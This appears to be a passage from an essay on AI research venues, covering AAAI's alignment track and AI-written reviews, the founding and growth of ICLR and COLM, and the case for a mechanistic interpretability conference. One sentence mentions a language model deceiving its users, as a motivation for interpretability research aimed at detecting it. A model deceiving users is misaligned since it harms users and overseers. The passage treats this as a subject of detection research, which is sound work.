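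The alignment community has no formal control over the track. AAAI decides where and when the conference meets, how long papers can be and whether the track continues. It can also change the track's subject, as it did when it renamed the track for verified and robust systems twice in two years. Researchers in that field could still submit, and three of the 66 papers in 2025 have neural network verification in their titles, but the field no longer had a track named after it.

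AAAI also makes the larger decisions about peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2026 conference gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers under full review an extra review written by AI. The system checked each paper in stages, criticized its own draft and gave no score. Producing the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Respondents to a voluntary survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but found them more likely to dwell on minor issues.

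AAAI's executive council and its conference, ethics and program committees oversaw the experiment. Alignment researchers study how far people can rely on AI to check difficult work, so they might have wanted to design such a trial themselves, which they could have done at their own conference.

### Track or separate conference?

The track's chairs want alignment to reach researchers who don't already work on it. AAAI (2025) describes the goal in its 2026 call as presenting alignment problems as "fundamental research questions on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". A separate conference would struggle to do this because it would mostly attract people who already agree. But a special track also sets alignment apart from the main program. If the chairs fully succeeded, researchers would submit this work to the main track, and reviewers there would know how to judge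 it.

AAAI makes a broader argument for staying together. It credits itself with having "incubated numerous AI sub-disciplines and conferences" while keeping the field of AI cohesive. These two achievements can conflict, because a community that AAAI incubates successfully may leave, as AIES did. AAAI remained the parent organization of AIES, so it lost less than it would have if the organizers had gone to another society.

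A track can also draw on the larger conference's reviewers. AAAI had more than 28,000 committee members in 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. But Biswas and colleagues note that such expansion brings in people who may have less experience, and most AAAI reviewers don't work on alignment. A separate conference could choose a few hundred specialists, if they were willing to do another round of reviewing each year.

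A track makes the most practical sense while a field is small. With 66 or 106 papers a year, alignment researchers get sessions, proceedings and a recognized name without having to raise money or sign a contract with a venue. The alignment track is already larger than AIES was in its last year beside AAAI, when it had 71 papers. Alignment researchers could also move to their own dates, as AIES did, and keep the support of AAAI's staff and publisher. Their papers would then no longer count as AAAI papers. AIES papers never had that status to lose, because AIES had its own proceedings from the start.

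## ICLR, COLM and the case for an interpretability conference

A research community can leave an established conference and remain part of mainstream machine learning. Deep learning researchers founded ICLR in 2013, and it is now a flagship conference. Language model researchers started COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, in 2024, and its third meeting sold out at 3,000 people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, now have to decide whether to start a conference too.

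### Why deep learning researchers founded ICLR

Older machine learning programs usually used features that a person had chosen, such as the edges in a photograph or how often a word appears in an email. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn both to extract useful features from raw data and to classify it. Researchers call the learned features a representation, hence the "Learning Representations" in ICLR's full name.

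Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun founded ICLR. In *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, they wrote that people interested in learned representations had no common venue, although the subject mattered to vision, speech and language research. The fairness researchers who founded FAT* had a similar problem, with workshops scattered across several technical fields.

Hostile reviewers don't seem to have been the main reason for founding ICLR. Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student, reviewed the conference's fourth year in KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016). He noted that NeurIPS and ICML had already been becoming more receptive to deep learning, but that the subject had no conference of its own. LeCun also wanted to change how scientists publish, and had argued since 2009 for reviewing papers in public.

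ICLR's founders built on an existing community. LeCun had run the Snowbird workshop, an annual meeting on machine learning that ended in 2012, and ICLR kept a workshop track for unfinished work to continue the tradition. ICLR first met from May 2 to 4, 2013, in Scottsdale, Arizona, alongside the AISTATS conference. A year later it met on its own in Banff, Canada.

### Reviewing in public

Authors submitted to the first ICLR by posting their papers on a public preprint server under their own names. The program committee then assigned anonymous reviewers, whose reviews appeared online. Anyone else could comment, but only under their real name. According to ICLR's call for papers, authors could reply and revise as often as they liked before the committee made its decisions. To keep reviewers from copying each other, the website hid a paper's other reviews from each reviewer until they had finished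 their own.

The website was an early version of OpenReview. *Open Scholarship and Peer Review* (Soergel, Saunders and McCallum, 2013), a paper by its developers, reports 67 submissions, 178 reviews and 119 responses from authors. People with no connection to the conference commented on nine papers, and one commenter found an error in a proof, which led to a revision. The organizers declared the experiment an "unmitigated success", although the developers had not yet finished surveying the participants.

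ICLR's *Conference Proceedings* lists 24 papers for that year. LeCun or Bengio co-wrote seven of them, a sign of how small the community was. But the program also included work on topic models, matrix factorization and other methods common in machine learning, so the conference was never only for neural network specialists.

When ICLR was new and unknown, young researchers could support it without giving up the credit they needed for a job. ICLR arranged for a journal to publish revised versions of selected papers. Papers that weren't chosen for a talk were non-archival, so their authors could still submit them to NeurIPS or ICML.

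By 2016 ICLR's review process had some obvious faults. Lipton disliked the star ratings that members of the public could give papers, and authors had asked him to comment on their work, presumably favorably. Most papers received no public comments at all. But he found the official reviews very good, and thought this was because the conference's narrow focus meant that reviewers knew the literature. He also valued the nearly 900 reviews that anyone could now read. Before submitting to ICLR, he had seen at most 20 reviews in more than two years as a student.

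### How ICLR became a flagship

Submissions to ICLR rose from 67 in 2013 to 19,525 in 2026, mostly because deep learning became the standard approach in machine learning. Researchers who had worked on other methods took up neural networks, so the founders didn't have to persuade a separate mainstream to read their papers. The 2027 conference invites work "from all areas of machine learning".

The established conferences also adopted some of ICLR's practices. NeurIPS and ICML now use OpenReview, though they hide authors' names during reviewing, as Lipton had recommended for at least some conferences. Counts of authors and citations would not measure this influence on the venues that ICLR had left.

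Because of this success, ICLR lost the quality that Lipton had praised. In 2026, it needed 18,054 reviewers to write 76,139 reviews, far more than a close-knit group of experts could write. A specialist in a small subfield may now find it as hard to get a knowledgeable reviewer at ICLR as at NeurIPS.

### Why COLM began

COLM's organizers made a similar case in 2024. According to COLM's *Conference on Language Modeling*, language models had become so capable that they raised research questions that related venues didn't usually cover. The organizers wanted people from several disciplines to help understand, improve and criticize the technology.

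COLM's 2025 call for papers uses "language model" in the broadest sense. Its list of topics begins with alignment, which includes fine-tuning, or further training of a model for particular uses. Many researchers elsewhere in machine learning fine-tune models every day.

| Year | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Philadelphia | 1,036 | 299 | 29% | Not public |
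| 2025 | Montreal | Not public | 418 | Not public | Over 1,000 |
| 2026 | San Francisco | 2,939 | 856 | 29% | 3,000 |

The 2024 figures come from Paper Copilot's *COLM 2024 Venue Overview*, and the 2025 acceptances from its *COLM 2025 Venue Overview*. The attendance in Montreal comes from *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a report by CNTR, a Brown University research center. The 2026 figures come from *Conference Report* (2026) by Klinger, a German professor of language processing. None of these sources specifies how COLM counted desk-rejected papers.

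COLM's 2025 acceptance rate was probably lower. A Hugging Face dataset of accepted papers lists submission numbers as high as about 1,950. If COLM numbered its submissions from 1 and reviewed nearly all of them, it accepted about 21%.

COLM has kept some features of a small meeting. In 2026 it ran one session at a time for three days, then held a day of workshops. Each half-day began with a keynote or panel, followed by four short talks and a poster session. This left time for talks on only 24 of the 856 papers, but everyone at the conference could hear all of them.

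### Objections to COLM

Klinger expected a conference on language models to feel narrow and was surprised that it didn't. He thought the program was as good as those of ACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on natural language processing, and he praised the reviews his own papers received. His judgment carries some weight because he mainly belongs to the community around those older conferences, though he is only one attendee.

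His report suggests another objection, that COLM may no longer be necessary. Language models now dominate ACL and EMNLP, and he suspects they are crowding out other subjects there. If so, the older conferences now cover the questions that COLM's founders thought they neglected. COLM's growth shows that authors want another venue for such papers, but many of those papers could have gone to ACL or ICML.

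The conference is also less international than some of its rivals. Americans made up 62% of COLM's authors in 2026 and researchers from China 10%. At ACL's 2025 meeting in Vienna, the shares were 19% and 50%. Klinger blamed travel, since Chinese researchers have trouble entering the United States more often than Europe. All three COLM meetings have been in North America, so holding one elsewhere would test his explanation.

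A new conference also adds a deadline that can conflict with existing ones. In March 2025 COLM postponed its submission dates by a day or two because authors were about to receive reviews from ICML and from the review system shared by ACL's conferences. The organizers also repeatedly answered questions about submitting the same paper to two places. The overlap inconvenienced authors, but it is good evidence that COLM draws on the same people as the older conferences.

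### What kept ICLR and COLM connected

The most important reason is probably that ICLR and COLM covered subjects useful to people with no special loyalty to either conference. A researcher building a translation system in 2015 needed to follow deep learning, and one building almost any AI product today needs to follow language models. An engineer can often finish a project without reading an audit of a hiring program, even though the audit may matter more to society.

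The two conferences also judge work by standards familiar to NeurIPS reviewers. Their papers mostly propose a method or explain how a model behaves, and support their claims with experiments or proofs. Many COLM authors publish regularly at other conferences. Yejin Choi had seven papers at COLM in both 2024 and 2025, and Graham Neubig had five in 2024. Both also publish at flagship conferences, so they don't have to choose between a career there and one at COLM.

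Companies have practical reasons to take part. Microsoft sponsored COLM in 2025, and in 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, presented its openly available language models there. Klinger heard that a third of the attendees came from outside universities, but he wasn't sure the figure was right. FAccT also has company sponsors, but its researchers often study the harm that companies do, so the relationship is more strained.

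ICLR and COLM both succeeded, and conferences that broke away and then faded would be much harder to find. ICLR also had unusually prominent founders. The comparison can therefore suggest what helps a new conference, but not how likely one is to succeed.

### The workshops on mechanistic interpretability

A neural network produces its answers through a very large number of simple calculations, and even its developers usually can't say what most of them are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. For example, they might switch off one part of a language model and check whether the model can still identify which person a pronoun refers to. Such work could help developers detect a model that deceives its users, because its calculations may contain evidence of the deception that isn't visible in its answers.

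The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a flagship conference took place at ICML in July 2024. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the organizers described the event as a belated sign that the field was gaining academic legitimacy. They accepted papers of up to four or eight pages and welcomed software, negative results and clearer explanations of earlier work. They received more than 140 papers, according to a copy of their website in Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*.

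The second workshop, at NeurIPS in December 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third. That is more than attended the first FAT* conference and about four times the attendance of the first SaTML, though everyone at the workshop could already have been at NeurIPS for other reasons.

The third workshop met at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. It reportedly received about 800 submissions and accepted fewer than 200, or under 25%, compared with 26.6% at the main conference. The workshop figures come from an aggregator's copy of June posts by Stella Biderman, who leads the AI research group EleutherAI, and others. The organizers don't seem to have published totals to confirm them.

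One reply to the posts cited an acceptance rate of 44%. That would mean about 350 acceptances if there were 800 submissions, or at most about 450 submissions if fewer than 200 papers got in. The two accounts can't both be right unless they use different counts, such as all submissions and only fully reviewed papers. Until the organizers release their numbers, the claim that the workshop was harder to get into than ICML is unproven. Even 450 submissions would be more than three times the 2024 total.

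### Why the acceptance rates aren't comparable

A lower acceptance rate wouldn't mean the workshop had higher standards, because the two meetings receive different papers. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) gives 23,918 submissions for the main conference, and their authors presumably considered most of them finished. The workshop was non-archival and invited work at any stage, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). Authors could submit a rough draft with little risk, since a rejection would not delay formal publication.

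Suppose a conference receives 100 finished papers and accepts 27. A workshop receives the same 100 papers plus 100 early drafts, and accepts 40 papers and five drafts. The workshop's overall acceptance rate is 22.5%, lower than the conference's 27%, even though it accepts 40% of the finished papers.

The workshop also welcomed papers already accepted at ICML or under review at NeurIPS, so the same work could count as a submission to three meetings within a few months. If the organizers rejected a paper that ICML had accepted, it may have been to make room for new work.

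A one-day workshop is more limited by space than a conference that can rent another hall. Its reviewers also have less time. Submissions to the workshop were due by May 8 and decisions by June 12, while a main-conference paper goes through several months of reviews and replies. A workshop rejection may therefore reflect limited poster space or a quick reading more than a serious flaw.

### The argument for a separate conference

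Whatever the exact rate, one day is too short for nearly 200 papers. Someone who spent two minutes at each poster would need more than six and a half hours, with no time left for talks. About 800 submissions would also make the workshop similar in size to COLM in its first year and FAccT in 2026, both of which lasted several days. But many workshop submissions are shorter or less complete, so a conference that required full papers would attract fewer.

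The workshop's future also depends on ICML's workshop chairs. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, chairs Neu and Paquette (2026) explained how they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals. They thought that about 70 would have made great workshops, so they rejected roughly 26 of those for lack of room. They also considered in each case whether an established group should run its workshop again or let newcomers cover the same topic. The mechanistic interpretability workshop got a place, and its attendance would help a future proposal, but its organizers can't promise students that it will return.

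A conference could also give formal credit for work that interpretability researchers value but flagship reviewers may not. The first workshop asked for negative results, for example, because reporting a failed attempt to explain a model can save other researchers months of work. At a flagship conference, a reviewer from another area might see only a method that didn't work. If the field had its own proceedings, organizers could choose reviewers who know which failures are informative.

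An interpretability conference would have plenty to discuss. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their 2026 program around a dispute between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Broadly, the pragmatic side wants tools that help with a particular problem, even if most of the network remains unexplained, while the ambitious side hopes to work out the network's mechanisms in detail. Specialists could debate this for days, but many other ICML attendees would probably lose interest.

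### The case for staying

Interpretability researchers still need to convince other people that their work is useful. At a different ICML workshop in 2025, someone asked a panel how to interest computer vision and language researchers, who, the questioner said, often see little use in interpretability. One panelist joked that there was no need to convince anyone to join, according to an attendee's account in *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*. If the questioner was right, few of those researchers would travel to a separate interpretability conference.

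Lee and Arcuschin Moreno made the opposite case for ICML in their proposal. They called interpretability "cross-cutting", since anyone who has trained a neural network has probably wondered how it works. A workshop at ICML can reach such people when they have a free afternoon. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno had to persuade ICML's chairs, so they emphasized the subject's wide appeal, but the size of the 2025 audience supports that claim.

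The main conferences also accept this research. Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak of Heidelberg University published a faster method for interpreting transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at ICML in 2026. The program chairs made it a spotlight, a distinction for the top 2.2% of submissions. The workshop's rules would have let them present it again to specialists on the last weekend while keeping full credit for the conference paper. With a separate archival conference, authors would normally have to choose between the two audiences.

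COLM is another option, at least for work on language models. Eight of the papers it accepted in 2024 listed "interpretability" as a keyword. SaTML's experience suggests that a specialized conference may stay small while the leading researchers in its field keep sending much of their work to larger ones.

Mechanistic interpretability would start from a fairly strong position by the tests that ICLR and COLM passed. Its researchers use the same models and mathematics as other machine learning researchers, and AI companies employ many of them. The keynote speakers in 2025 included Chris Olah of Anthropic and Been Kim of Google DeepMind. But a researcher can still train a good model without reading interpretability papers. If interpretability methods become a routine part of building and testing models, a separate conference would have a better chance of keeping its wider audience.

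### Arrangements short of a conference

Interpretability researchers could get some of the benefits of their own conference without leaving the larger ones. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language-processing networks, held its ninth meeting alongside EMNLP in Budapest in October 2026. Its call for papers invited both non-archival work and archival papers, which appear in the workshop's own proceedings. Authors can get a formal publication and still meet EMNLP's wider audience, although their CVs will list it as a workshop paper.

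Mechanistic interpretability researchers could also follow the model of ICLR's first year and hold their own conference alongside ICML or NeurIPS, with formal publication for some papers and a non-archival option for the rest. The organizers would learn how many authors wanted to publish there before asking anyone to pay for a separate trip. But they would need the host's agreement, and a flagship conference that already turns away good workshops for lack of space might refuse.

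No one seems to have announced a full conference on mechanistic interpretability as of early December 2026, but smaller independent meetings exist. NEMI, a workshop for researchers in and around New England, met for the third time in August at Boston University. The next meeting on the calendar, a five-day seminar called *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models*, is even smaller. It is scheduled for October 2027 at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science.
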